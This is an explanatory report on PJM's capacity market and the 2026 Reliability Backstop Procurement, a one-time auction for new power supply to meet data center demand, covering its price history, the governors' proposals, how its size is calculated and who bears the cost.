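# The emergency power auction for data centers in PJM: design, cost assignment and contract terms

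## PJM's capacity market and the shortage of power plants

The Reliability Backstop Procurement is a one-time auction in which PJM Interconnection, the largest electric grid operator in the United States, plans to buy long-term commitments from new power plants and other new resources, chiefly to cover the demand that data centers are adding to its system. In January 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states urged PJM to hold such an auction. PJM filed a design with its federal regulator in July and an amended version in October, under which bidding would open on March 1, 2027. The auction would run alongside PJM's capacity market, which has served the same general purpose since 2007. Most of the auction's rules are hard to understand without knowing how the capacity market works and why it no longer brings in enough supply.

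### Why PJM buys capacity separately from energy

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. More than 67 million people live there, according to PJM (2026). Other companies own the power plants and the wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve PJM's market rules but does not set the resulting prices, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025).

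A power plant in PJM can sell two main products, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity it generates, and capacity is a commitment to be available when the grid needs it. Large customers can also sell capacity by promising to cut their demand on request.

The second product exists because some plants run very little. A gas turbine that runs only on the hottest afternoons and coldest nights may not sell enough energy to cover its fixed costs. Economists call this gap "missing money". Texas relies mostly on very high energy prices when supply is tight to fill it. In states with traditional monopoly utilities, regulators plan how many plants the system needs and see that they get built. PJM instead holds auctions for capacity.

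*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study from New Jersey's utility regulator, describes PJM's first capacity market, a daily market that opened in 1999. Prices were near zero, far too low to pay for a new plant. PJM replaced the daily market in 2007 with the present capacity market, formally the Reliability Pricing Model.

### How a base auction works

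The main event is the base auction (formally the Base Residual Auction), which covers one delivery year, from June 1 to May 31. PJM starts by working out how much capacity it needs. Its model runs through 40,300 simulated years, combining 31 years of weather records with forecast demand and random plant failures, and adds reserves until supply falls short on only one day in ten years on average. The quantity that meets this standard is the reliability requirement. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* give the formula:

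reliability requirement = forecast peak demand × (1 + reserve margin) × average accreditation factor

For 2028/2029, the reserve margin was 20 percent and the requirement was 156,013 megawatts (MW). PJM's figures imply a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW and an average accreditation factor of about 0.78. The requirement is lower than the peak because it is measured in accredited capacity. Meeting it takes about 199,000 MW of installed capacity.

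The accreditation factor converts a plant's nameplate capacity into accredited capacity, the megawatts its owner may sell. PJM estimates how much each class of plant would help when supply is short and compares that with an imaginary plant that never fails. If 100 MW of eight-hour batteries help as much as 70 MW of the imaginary plant, their owner can sell 70 MW. The factors change every year. The factor for eight-hour batteries rose from 62 percent for 2026/2027 to 70 percent for 2027/2028. PJM also discounts the capacity of gas plants, because many of them failed together in the cold of Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. PJM tightened its method after that storm and first used the new one in the July 2024 auction.

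PJM then draws the demand curve itself, because most customers pay retail rates that shield them from wholesale scarcity prices and so can't show what reliability is worth to them. In the current version, the price stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99 percent of the requirement, falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and reaches zero at 106 percent. The maximum depends on the cost of new entry, which is the yearly revenue that the builder of a new gas turbine would need. It is 1.15 times that cost minus 0.75 times the turbine's expected net earnings from energy and related services, but at least 0.2 times the cost. The curve is steep, though less so than the vertical one in the older market. FERC accepted the slope in 2006 partly because it expected steadier prices to make plants cheaper to finance.

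The owners of nearly all existing plants must offer their capacity in the auction. PJM caps their offers when a few large suppliers could otherwise dictate the price, which is the case in almost every auction. PJM ranks the offers from lowest to highest price. Every accepted seller receives the clearing price, which is the price where the ranked offers meet the demand curve, even if it offered to sell for less. If the offers run out before they reach the curve, PJM uses the price at the point on the curve directly above the last megawatt, according to the law-firm publication Troutman Energy Report. An area can clear at a higher price than the rest of PJM if the transmission lines into it are too weak.

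Defenders of the single price argue that it encourages owners to offer at their true cost. Critics point out that when the price is high enough to bring in one new plant, every old plant that would have stayed open for less also receives it. Both are right, and the second point explains why a fairly small increase in demand can add billions of dollars to the total bill.

A winning seller commits for one delivery year and must sell again for the next. The base auction is normally held three years ahead, which gives a winning developer time to build, and smaller auctions in between adjust for changes in the forecast. Repeated delays over rule changes have shortened that lead time. PJM held the 2028/2029 auction only about 23 months before the delivery year and expects to return to the normal schedule with the May 2027 auction.

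### From the clearing price to the customer's bill

PJM bills capacity to load-serving entities, the utilities and retail suppliers that buy wholesale power for end customers. It does not bill households or data centers directly. Each load-serving entity pays its zone's clearing price multiplied by the capacity PJM assigns to it, which is based on its customers' share of peak demand. A supplier whose customers account for 2 percent of the peak is assigned about 2 percent of the capacity, however little power they use during the rest of the year.

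Capacity prices are stated in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for one megawatt of accredited capacity for one day. A supplier responsible for 1,000 MW would pay about $10.6 million a year at $28.92 per megawatt-day and about $119 million at $325. Suppliers that own plants or hold long-term contracts can offset the charge. The rest pass it on to customers, usually with a delay and under state regulators' oversight. In New Jersey, where the standard supply contracts had given customers no long-term protection against capacity prices, average electricity bills rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025. Lahvis and colleagues identify capacity prices as one of the causes.

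Peak-share billing divides the megawatts of capacity among suppliers, regardless of whose demand pushed up the price. When a data center opens, its supplier pays for the capacity the data center needs, but a supplier that serves only households also pays the higher price on the same number of megawatts as before.

### Record prices and two shortfalls

For years PJM had more capacity than it needed and paid little for it. The turn came in July 2024, with the auction for 2025/2026. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the series:

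| Delivery year | Clearing price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin needed | Reserve margin obtained | Cleared capacity times price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/2023 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% | $3.9 billion |
| 2023/2024 | $34.13 | 14.9% | 20.3% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.6% | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
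| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The last column overstates what customers pay, since suppliers with their own plants or contracts are not exposed to the full price.

Observers agree that plant retirements, rising demand forecasts and new PJM rules caused the jump in capacity prices in 2024, but they disagree about how much each contributed. PJM's independent market monitor put much of the blame on the rule changes, above all the new accreditation method. PJM replied that supply would have been just as tight under the old method, and that the important change was a better model of risk, which showed how exposed the system was in winter.

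The next auction, for 2026/2027, cleared just 139 MW above the requirement, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. The auction for 2027/2028, held in December 2025, produced the first shortfall across the whole region. PJM ended up 6,623 MW short, according to its *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025). It later put the gap at 6,517 MW, after crediting customers who had promised to use less power when prices rise. PJM blamed the surge in data center demand and problems in global supply chains.

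The July 2026 auction, for 2028/2029, also cleared at the cap and left a shortfall of 6,831 MW. Sellers offered 3,447 MW more than in December, but new generators and upgrades to existing ones accounted for only 525 MW of that. Most of the increase came from higher accreditation factors and from owners who had not taken part in the previous auction. The revision of those factors also raised the requirement. PJM increased it by 3,613 MW, of which only about 1,300 MW reflected higher forecast demand.

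PJM describes a shortfall of this kind as running with smaller reserves and at greater risk, which does not make blackouts certain. It expects its summer peak demand to rise from 156,000 MW in 2026 to 183,000 MW in 2030 and 222,000 MW in 2036, mostly because of data centers.

### What data centers have added to the bill

The most often cited figures in this debate come from the market monitor. The slides in Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) define its measure as the increase in capacity revenue that results from including data centers in the forecast of peak demand. For 2027/2028, the auction cost $16.4 billion and would have cost about $9.9 billion without data centers in the forecast. The difference is $6.5 billion, or 40 percent of the actual cost. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported in January 2026 that about $6.2 billion of the difference came from data centers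 not yet built.

The total cost attributed to data centers over several auctions depends on whether existing data centers are included. For the three auctions from July 2024 to December 2025, existing and forecast data centers together account for $23.1 billion of $47.2 billion, or 49 percent, as Bloomberg reported in *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). Forecast data centers alone account for $21.3 billion, or 45 percent. After the July 2026 auction, the monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for another $6.3 billion, or 38 percent of that auction's cost, and for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion over four auctions. The new total equals the earlier $23.1 billion plus $6.3 billion, so it evidently includes both existing and forecast data centers.

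These sums are the extra amount that all buyers together owe, not what data centers paid or the price of the capacity they will use. Most of the extra amount comes from the higher price on megawatts that serve everyone else. The sums also depend on a hypothetical auction without data centers. Had prices stayed low, some old plants might have closed, and the bill without data centers would then have been higher than the monitor calculated. The percentages are therefore rough, but this hardly changes the main finding, because demand growth on this scale was bound to be expensive in a market with almost no spare capacity.

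### The price collar

The cap in the table is a temporary price limit that grew out of a complaint to FERC. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, filed the complaint on December 30, 2024, against the maximum price on PJM's demand curve. Shapiro argued that customers could pay up to $20.4 billion extra over two delivery years and get nothing for it, because developers could not respond to high prices while their projects waited in PJM's backlog of grid connection requests and auctions took place so close to the delivery year. The governors of Delaware, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey backed the complaint. The plant owner Constellation and two trade groups for power producers opposed it.

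PJM maintained that its existing rules were fair but settled, agreeing to propose a price collar for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years, with a cap of about $325 per megawatt-day and a floor of about $175. FERC approved the deal in April 2025. Without the collar, the cap for 2026/2027 would have been about $500 and the floor zero, according to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025). The collar lowered the cap and raised the floor by about $175 each, giving plant owners some protection in exchange for the revenue they might lose. The exact cap shifts slightly each year with the accreditation factor of PJM's reference gas turbine, which accounts for the different figures of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00.

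In February 2026 PJM asked to keep the collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 while it worked on a broader redesign of its markets, and FERC agreed on April 28. As of July, PJM still had the 2029/2030 auction, the last one under the collar, scheduled for December 2026.

PJM concedes that the price cap can reduce investment in new plants, but its own simulation suggests that the cap made almost no difference to the quantity it bought in July 2026. Without the collar, the simulated auction cleared at $554.72 in most of the region and at $776.69 in the Chicago utility ComEd's zone. It cost $13.3 billion more and secured only 77 MW of extra capacity. However, the simulation used the offers that sellers had actually made, and PJM does not know what they would have offered without a cap. The simulation therefore shows that a higher price would have secured almost no additional capacity from those offers,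 but it does not account for developers who gave up on projects because of the cap.

### Why a one-year price may not finance a power plant

High capacity prices are meant to keep existing power plants open and to bring in new ones, and so far they have done only the first. In 2025, an owner could avoid annual costs of about $149 per megawatt-day by shutting down a combined-cycle gas plant, and about $130 by shutting down a simple gas turbine. The old capacity price of $28.92 per megawatt-day did not cover those costs, but the newer price of $269.92 did, which gave owners a good reason to keep their plants open.

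At the 2028/2029 cap, one megawatt of new gas turbine earns about $94,000 a year from capacity. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates that a new gas plant now costs as much as $3,000 per kilowatt, or $3 million per megawatt, compared with $1,100 per kilowatt in a 2022 estimate. Leaving aside interest, running costs and energy revenue, a plant would need 32 years of capacity payments at the cap to recover the higher cost and about 12 to recover the lower one. The auction guarantees only one year of payments. Beyond that, a lender has to guess at future prices in a market that fell from $140 to $28.92 in three auctions and then rose ninefold in the next. A developer planning to open in the summer of 2030 does not know what the maximum price will be, because the collar ends that May and no rules exist yet to replace it. Demand is just as hard to predict, and the price could collapse soon after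 the plant opens if the data centers in the forecast never arrive.

PJM similarly concluded in May 2026 that a one-year price commitment does not bring in enough new supply under present conditions. The same one-year auctions kept reserves above target for most of their history, at prices far below today's, but demand was growing more slowly then and equipment was much cheaper. Permits and turbine shortages are also holding plants back, and a longer contract does not directly address either problem.

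Before the capacity market opened, New Jersey warned that yearly prices would be too volatile to support the financing of new plants. In 2011, a state law ordered its distribution utilities, which own the local wires, to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity at fixed prices. Under these contracts for differences, the plants had to sell their capacity in PJM's auction. If the auction price was below the contract price, the utilities and their customers paid the difference, and if it was above, they kept the excess. Federal courts struck the program down in 2013 and 2014 because it replaced a wholesale price that only FERC may regulate, and in 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a similar program in Maryland. Buyers and sellers can still sign long contracts voluntarily, but New Jersey's suppliers have bought almost all their capacity in the yearly auctions. After those rulings, a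 state that wanted to guarantee new plants a long-term price on top of the auction had to go through PJM and FERC. In January 2026, the governors of all 13 PJM states did so jointly with the White House.

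## What the White House and the governors proposed in January 2026

The governors and the White House put their request to PJM in the *Statement of Principles Regarding PJM* (2026), issued by the National Energy Dominance Council, the White House's energy policy body. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the council's chair, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright, its vice chair, signed for the administration. The governors of all 13 PJM states also signed. Five of the states are on the Atlantic coast (New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina), and the other eight are Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee, Indiana, Michigan and Illinois. Most of the signatures date from January 15, and the signers announced the agreement on January 16. According to CBS News, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, attended the announcement with two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland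 and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania. PJM did not attend, and its spokesman told Utility Dive that it had not been invited.

The states had been organizing for months before the federal government joined them in the January agreement. The National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* traces the alliance to a meeting the association held in June 2025, where governors' aides agreed to seek two seats on PJM's board. Ten governors then wrote to the board, and 11 governors announced plans in September for a permanent PJM Governors' Collaborative.

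### The requests to PJM

The association's summary and Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Statement with PJM's own plans, together give the full list. The signers asked PJM to:

- hold a "Reliability Backstop Auction" for new capacity, starting no later than September 2026, and guarantee the winners a price for 15 years;
- charge the cost to load-serving entities with new data centers that have neither secured new capacity of their own nor agreed to be curtailable (to cut their demand when the grid is short), and divide any remainder among load-serving entities according to how much capacity they still lack;
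- keep the price collar at its existing level for the next two base auctions, which cover 2028/2029 and 2029/2030;
- count a large new customer in the demand forecast only if it has made a verifiable commitment, such as a signed service agreement or posted collateral;
- finish grid connection studies within 150 days, and give priority to the auction's winners and to projects in the Reliability Resource Initiative, an earlier PJM fast track;
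- reform the capacity market in time for the May 2027 base auction, to bring PJM back to "market fundamentals".

They also told PJM to file the necessary rules quickly, because in their view it needed no further consultation.

Some of these requests conflict. A 15-year guarantee makes plants easier to finance than one-year prices do, but a longer price collar limits what a plant can earn outside the guarantee, which gives developers another reason to wait for the guarantee. Neither measure looks much like a return to market fundamentals. The signers responded that the auction and the collar are temporary and that the reformed market would take over afterwards.

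Slow studies may also have become a smaller part of the problem by the time the White House and the governors asked for faster ones. The governors' association cites a finding by the Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research group, that projects which began operating in 2025 had spent more than eight years on average getting connected. In a February reply to two of the governors, PJM (2026) wrote that it had since replaced that process, and that a project applying now would get a connection agreement in one to two years. About 57 gigawatts (GW, or thousands of megawatts) of projects already had agreements and needed no further study. Both accounts can be true, since the plants that opened in 2025 had joined the queue long before. But one to two years is still much longer than 150 days, and faster studies would not help developers who already have an agreement but have not started building.

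### What the governors promised

In return, the governors promised to use "all available authorities" to have their utility commissions set rates that pass the auction's cost on to new data centers, with the same exemption for those that have secured capacity or agreed to let their power be curtailed. PJM needed that promise because it bills load-serving entities, and state regulators decide how those companies divide the cost among households, factories and data centers.

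PJM's chief executive sent the governors a reminder on May 5 (Mills, 2026). He warned that if a state had no such rules when PJM ran the auction, the cost could fall on its other consumers. He added that uncertainty about who would pay could provoke protests at FERC and keep participants away. By then Youngkin and New Jersey's Phil Murphy had left office, so the reminder went to their successors, Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill. It also went to the mayor of Washington, D.C., who had not signed the Statement.

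Even if every governor kept the promise, some households could still be charged under the Statement. A supplier that is short of capacity but serves no new data centers could owe part of the remainder, and it would have no data center to pass the charge on to. Burgum nevertheless said that the agreement would power the region "without charging its citizens a cent". The press release that carried his remark, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), also includes the more modest claim that data centers would "pay more for new generation than residential customers", which is closer to the actual terms.

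The agreement was not binding. PJM's rules change only if PJM files a revision and FERC accepts it, or if FERC orders a change itself. Burgum called the plan "essentially guidance". Analysts at the research firm Capstone told clients that it was "policy signaling, not an imminent market reform", and that an auction was at least six to 12 months away.

### The "$15 billion" of new plants

The $15 billion figure in most headlines about the agreement comes from the administration's publicity. The Department of Energy, in *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), described the aim as building "more than $15 billion of reliable baseload power generation". The sum is a rough construction cost for the plants the auction might bring in, not a budget for PJM or an estimate of what data centers would pay over 15 years.

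*Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom*, a Bloomberg story carried by Energy Connects, equates the $15 billion with up to 7.5 GW of capacity, or $2,000 per kilowatt. Some estimates now put the cost of a new gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt, and at that price the same money would build 5 GW. In December 2025, PJM had come up 6,623 MW short in accredited capacity. At its average accreditation factor of about 0.78, 7.5 GW of plants would count for only about 5,900 MW, so the $15 billion was in the right range for the shortfall but probably too small to close it.

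The Department of the Interior went further in *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026), announcing that "a coalition of leading technology companies" had committed to funding the new plants. It did not name the companies, and only the two secretaries and the governors signed the Statement. Under the Statement's terms, PJM and state regulators would charge technology companies whether or not they had volunteered to pay.

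### Who was supposed to bid

Early press accounts described a different auction from the one in the Statement. Utility Dive reported that data center owners would bid on 15-year power purchase agreements, and Bloomberg reported that technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts. In the Statement, PJM buys the capacity from developers and then assigns the cost to load-serving entities, and technology companies do not have to take part.

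Suppose that PJM's forecast includes 1,000 MW of new data centers without any supply of their own. In the auction that the press described, the data centers' owners sign for as much as they want. If they sign for 600 MW, developers build only 600 MW, and each owner owes its payments for 15 years even if it cancels its data center. In the Statement's auction, PJM buys the full 1,000 MW based on its forecast. If only 600 MW of data centers then open, somebody still has to pay for the other 400 MW, and it may be a supplier with mostly household customers.

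The Energy Department promised in its fact sheet that data centers would pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not". A signed contract would secure those payments almost automatically. Securing them under the Statement would be much harder, because PJM would charge a supplier, the supplier would charge a class of customers, and a data center that was never built would not be among them. Someone would have to get its owner's signature or collateral well in advance.

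The two auctions would also be for different products. A power purchase agreement normally covers the electricity a plant produces, so a technology company that signed one would know much of its power bill for 15 years. The Statement asks PJM to buy only capacity, so a data center would still have to buy energy separately.

There is still a good argument for making PJM the buyer. Everyone on the grid shares its reserves, so a data center owner could sit out a voluntary auction, let competitors pay for new plants and still benefit from the extra reliability. Central buying prevents this and can fill the whole gap. Consumer advocates for Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware nevertheless preferred a voluntary purchase. Their *Reliability Backstop Mechanism* (2026), a presentation to PJM's members in February, proposed that each data center either secure its own supply, agree to be curtailable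 or take on a commitment in the backstop auction. The data centers that made the auction necessary would carry all the responsibility, directly or through their suppliers. The proposal would also have dealt with free riders, because an owner who refused to pay would have had to accept being cut off first.

### PJM's own letter and the unused backstop rule

PJM's board published its own plan on the same day as the announcement. The plan, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (PJM, 2026), closed months of accelerated consultation on large loads. Behr (2026), in *White House, states plunge into power market politics*, described PJM as pushing back against the coalition without directly addressing its proposal. The board's plan overlapped with that proposal more than this description suggests, since the board also wanted a backstop purchase, better forecasts, quicker connections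 for some new plants and a review of the capacity market.

PJM's tariff, the rulebook on file with FERC, already contained a backstop rule for emergency purchases of capacity. PJM could use it only after three capacity auctions in a row had fallen short of the reliability requirement, and would then have to ask FERC to approve the purchase, according to Latham & Watkins. The first two shortfalls came in the auctions of December 2025 and July 2026, and the third could come no earlier than December 2026, so the rule did not allow an emergency auction by September 2026. PJM's board told its staff to draft a way around the wait and conceded that the existing rule lacked the detail needed to run a purchase at all.

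That concession was also the board's reason for consulting members further, which the governors and the White House had called unnecessary. The board set no auction date or contract length. It asked only that the design specify price, term and quantity, and that PJM buy enough to meet the full reliability requirement. It pointed staff to a proposal from three power companies, Constellation, Talen and CPower, and three technology companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It also said it did not want PJM to become a permanent buyer of long-term capacity.

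The Statement would assign costs first to suppliers with new data centers that lack their own supply. The board asked staff to consider charging suppliers that are short of capacity because demand in their areas has grown. These would be the same companies in most places, but under the board's wording a supplier could also owe money because of a new factory. The board also defined a large load as any single addition of 50 MW or more, whatever the type of customer.

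The board went beyond the Statement on one matter, an approach it called "connect and manage". New large loads that do not bring their own generation could connect, but in an emergency they would have to cut their demand or switch to backup generators before PJM called on the customers it pays to do so. The board expected this to happen rarely and for short periods. These loads would stay in the capacity market. The board argued that removing them would probably not bring the price below its maximum, because supply was so tight, and would shift capacity costs from data centers to existing customers.

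The governors got their way fastest on the price collar. In its January letter, the board only asked for comments, noting that a collar might hide the market's true price and discourage new plants. Less than four weeks later, in PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026), the board counted the Statement among the feedback in favor of an extension.

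### First reactions

Shares in companies that own existing power plants fell on the morning of the announcement. Constellation lost 9.7 percent, Talen 8.7 percent, Vistra 7.4 percent and NRG 3.3 percent, according to Utility Dive. Extending the price collar would limit what these companies earn from those plants, and they would later face subsidized competitors. The market monitor had estimated that the collar cut capacity costs by $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, and most of that money would otherwise have gone to existing plants.

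Paul Segal, the head of the power producer LS Power, accepted an auction paid for by large loads as "a useful bridge", provided that the price cap was not extended and every technology could compete. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, backed the plan. It had been urging PJM since October to allow more ways of adding plants, including utility ownership.

Environmental groups disagreed about the plan. The Sierra Club (2026) welcomed the agreement, saying it included many of the consumer protections the group had urged PJM to adopt in December. Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize ‘Glaring’ Omission in White House Plan* reports that other advocates worried the plan would favor gas plants over the renewable projects stuck in PJM's connection backlog. The requests, as Latham & Watkins summarize them, refer to new capacity of any kind. The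 administration's publicity gave the advocates more reason for concern. In it, the administration referred throughout to "baseload" plants, a term the Energy Department applied to coal, gas and nuclear power, and blamed the region's troubles on policies that favored wind and solar.

Two of the signers, JB Pritzker of Illinois and Murphy of New Jersey, shared some of that worry. In a letter to PJM's board, they supported the collar and the charge on data centers but insisted that the plan must not sabotage the growth of clean, cheap energy (Governors of Illinois and New Jersey, 2026). They also wanted protection from federal interference in clean power projects and a larger role for states in PJM's decisions.

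The coalition agreed on remedies but not on what had gone wrong. The Energy Department said PJM had "forced" nearly 17 GW of power plants offline between 2020 and 2025, and blamed the Biden administration's policies. However, the plants' owners decide when to close them. The department's longer list of about 60 GW of past and planned retirements covers 2011 to 2028, a period longer than any one administration. Pritzker and Murphy replied that the crisis was happening on the Trump administration's watch.

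Each signer could also present the deal as a win at home. Shapiro said the White House was "following Pennsylvania's lead" (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Gov Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap*). Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, told PJM's board in a February letter (Ohio Governor's Office, 2026) that his state had already made data centers in one utility's territory pay for the infrastructure they require. Developers had applied to build more than 5,000 MW of new gas plants in Ohio since January 2025, but he said no state could secure reliability alone.

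### From the April proposal to the July filing

PJM's first full design, in April, put private deals ahead of its own purchase. Power suppliers and large customers would have had six months from September 2026 to sign contracts, with PJM helping to match them, and in March 2027 PJM would have started buying whatever was still needed (Gravel2Gavel, *PJM's Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal*). Energy Central reported that FERC's commissioners sharply criticized the March date at a meeting on April 16 because the White House had asked for September. On May 19, PJM's board told members that it wanted to move the purchase up, possibly to September 2026 (New Project Media, *PJM to expedite emergency backstop procurement*). Under the staff's final proposal of June 30 (PJM, 2026), PJM would buy for the whole region and divide the cost according to the growth in demand it forecast for each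 area between 2026 and 2028, with the shares fixed for 15 years. The board's own version, issued on July 27 in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), based the quantity on the shortfall in that month's base auction and scheduled the selection of winners for October 22 to December 2. There was no longer a separate phase for private contracts, but the American Public Power Association notes that each qualifying contract would reduce the amount PJM had to buy. PJM filed this design with FERC on July 31.

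FERC accepted the filing on September 29 but suspended it. PJM filed an amended version on October 29 that would open bidding on March 1, 2027. That is the same month PJM proposed in April, and five months after the deadline the governors and the White House had set.

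## How much capacity the auction would buy

In the July filing, the size of the purchase depended on a single auction result. The base auction for 2028/2029 had fallen 6,831.3 MW short of the reliability requirement earlier that month, and PJM made that number its initial target. It would buy less if data centers or utilities had found new supply of their own. PJM and Charles River Associates' *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), an August presentation by PJM and the consulting firm that helps it run the auction, contains the formula:

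final target = initial target − qualifying new supply − demand that has opted out

All of these figures are in accredited capacity. The October amendment keeps the same approach, but PJM would first recalculate the shortfall with newer information, according to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), an article on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines. PJM still put the shortfall at about 6,800 MW when it filed the amendment, but that figure could change a great deal before PJM buys any capacity.

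The target is one number for the whole region, so a new plant near Chicago would count as much toward it as one in northern Virginia, where far more of the data centers are. PJM justified this in its June proposal, *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026), by saying that it does not project local transmission limits 15 years ahead. It also warned that large loads in poorly supplied areas could face a higher risk of losing power if the new plants are built in the wrong places.

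### What PJM subtracts

The deductions are meant to avoid buying capacity twice for the same data center. The January principles would have exempted a data center with its own new supply from the auction's cost. The July design also subtracts that supply from the amount PJM buys.

The supply must be new and in service by June 1, 2032. New plants, expansions of existing plants, restarted plants that closed before April 10, 2026, and new commitments by customers to cut demand all qualify. PJM would also count extra capacity from a switch to a more efficient fuel, or from a project that uses spare room on an existing plant's grid connection, but neither may bid in the auction.

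PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), its detailed rules for the July version, lists the documents it would accept:

- for a privately contracted plant, a signed contract that covers at least five delivery years;
- for a plant that a utility will build or buy for its own customers, a long-term resource plan that the utility's regulator has approved or accepted, plus either a place in PJM's connection queue or a signed contract of at least five years;
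- for a large load that will cut its own demand, a signed commitment with a company that sells such cuts in PJM's market, running from the second follow-up auction for 2028/2029 through the 2032/2033 delivery year. The customer can get out of the commitment by buying qualifying generation or storage instead.

In every case the new customer needs a signed service agreement for its power. For the two kinds of plant, the agreement must also show that the customer will start up in 2027/2028 or 2028/2029. A developer therefore can't reduce the amount the auction buys by contracting with a speculative data center or one planned for 2031. Utilities, suppliers, data centers and others may submit the evidence.

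The five-year minimum for private contracts is generous. An auction winner can receive a commitment of up to 15 years, yet a five-year private contract removes the same number of megawatts from the target. The plant will probably still be running in the sixth year, but the deduction rules don't require it to keep serving the data center it was built for.

PJM limits the deductions in each area, usually the part of a transmission zone that one distribution utility serves. The limit is 0.9401 times the growth in large loads that PJM's January 2026 forecast shows for the area between the summers of 2026 and 2028. The multiplier is the accredited capacity PJM needs for each megawatt of forecast peak demand, including reserves. A plant with 800 MW of accredited capacity would cover about 851 MW of data centers. In June, PJM had proposed a looser limit that counted all the large loads in an area's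 2028 forecast, including those it already expected in 2026. Under either limit, excess supply signed up for one area can't reduce purchases for other areas.

### A worked example

PJM and Charles River Associates illustrate the calculation with two electric cooperatives in Dominion's zone in Virginia, using real forecast growth and hypothetical contracts.

Old Dominion Electric Cooperative expects 170.2 MW of growth and finds new supply for 130 MW of it. That takes 130 × 0.9401, or 122.2 MW of accredited capacity. Rappahannock Electric Cooperative covers all of its 673.8 MW, which takes 633.4 MW. There are no opt-outs, so the target becomes:

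6,831.3 − 122.2 − 633.4 = 6,075.7 MW

Rappahannock has now reached its limit. If it signed contracts for another 300 MW, the target would stay at 6,075.7 MW.

Other areas benefit from these contracts too. Before the deductions, Rappahannock's share of the target was only 509.6 MW, because existing plants could serve part of the region's growth. But Rappahannock covers all of its own growth, which takes 633.4 MW off the total. The combined share of the 12 other areas with a share of the target falls by about 147 MW, although they have done nothing. This gives utilities a slight reason to wait for their neighbors to sign first, but they have a stronger reason to sign themselves, because Rappahannock's own share drops to zero.

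Deductions could in principle eliminate the auction. Forecast growth across all areas is 9,033 MW, so the limits on deductions add up to about 8,490 MW of accredited capacity, which is more than the shortfall. Eliminating the auction would require contracts or commitments for roughly four-fifths of that growth by the deadline.

### Who is left out

Some utilities do not buy capacity through PJM's auctions. Under an option called the fixed resource requirement, they show PJM that their own plants and contracts cover all the capacity their customers need. The July filing excludes these utilities from the purchase target and the cost. An area that switches to this option after the purchase would still owe its share of the cost.

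Areas with no forecast growth in large loads also get no share. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026), a second presentation from late August, shows that 14 areas would divide the whole target. The four areas in Dominion's zone would take 39 percent, AEP's Ohio territory 22 percent, ComEd 13 percent and PPL in Pennsylvania 12 percent. The October amendment would base the shares on newer figures.

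The July filing also let distribution utilities opt out in two situations. The first was for utilities whose rates the state does not regulate, mainly municipal utilities and cooperatives. Such a utility had to document that it could not pass the cost on to the large loads responsible for it. It also needed written support from the governor, the authority over its retail rates and the data center involved. The data center would have little reason to refuse, since it would avoid the charge, and the rate authority for a municipal utility or cooperative is often its own governing body. The governor's support was therefore probably the only one that would be hard to get.

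An opt-out of this kind reduces the amount PJM buys without adding any supply, and the data center would still connect and draw on the same reserves as everyone else. Old Dominion, Rappahannock and a third cooperative in the zone, Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, account for 28 percent of the forecast growth. They might not all have qualified, but if all three had opted out completely, the target would have fallen by about 2,400 MW. PJM removed this opt-out in October.

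The October amendment kept the second opt-out, for areas with a peak-shaving program written into state law, but made it stricter. In such a program, customers use less power when demand is near its peak, and PJM can lower its forecast accordingly. Under the July rules, the utility had to promise a plan by September 30, 2027, and have it working by the 2028/2029 delivery year, but PJM set no minimum length for the plan. The amendment requires the plan to last at least five years, the same period as for private contracts.

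### Matching data centers with power plants

PJM would rather have data centers sign their own contracts, and it has set up a matchmaking service alongside the auction. Charles River Associates began with a confidential request for information from April 13 to May 6, 2026, and received about 450 replies from suppliers, large customers and regulators. Most suppliers and customers who replied preferred private contracts to a central purchase and said they were ready to start, though their replies did not commit them to signing anything.

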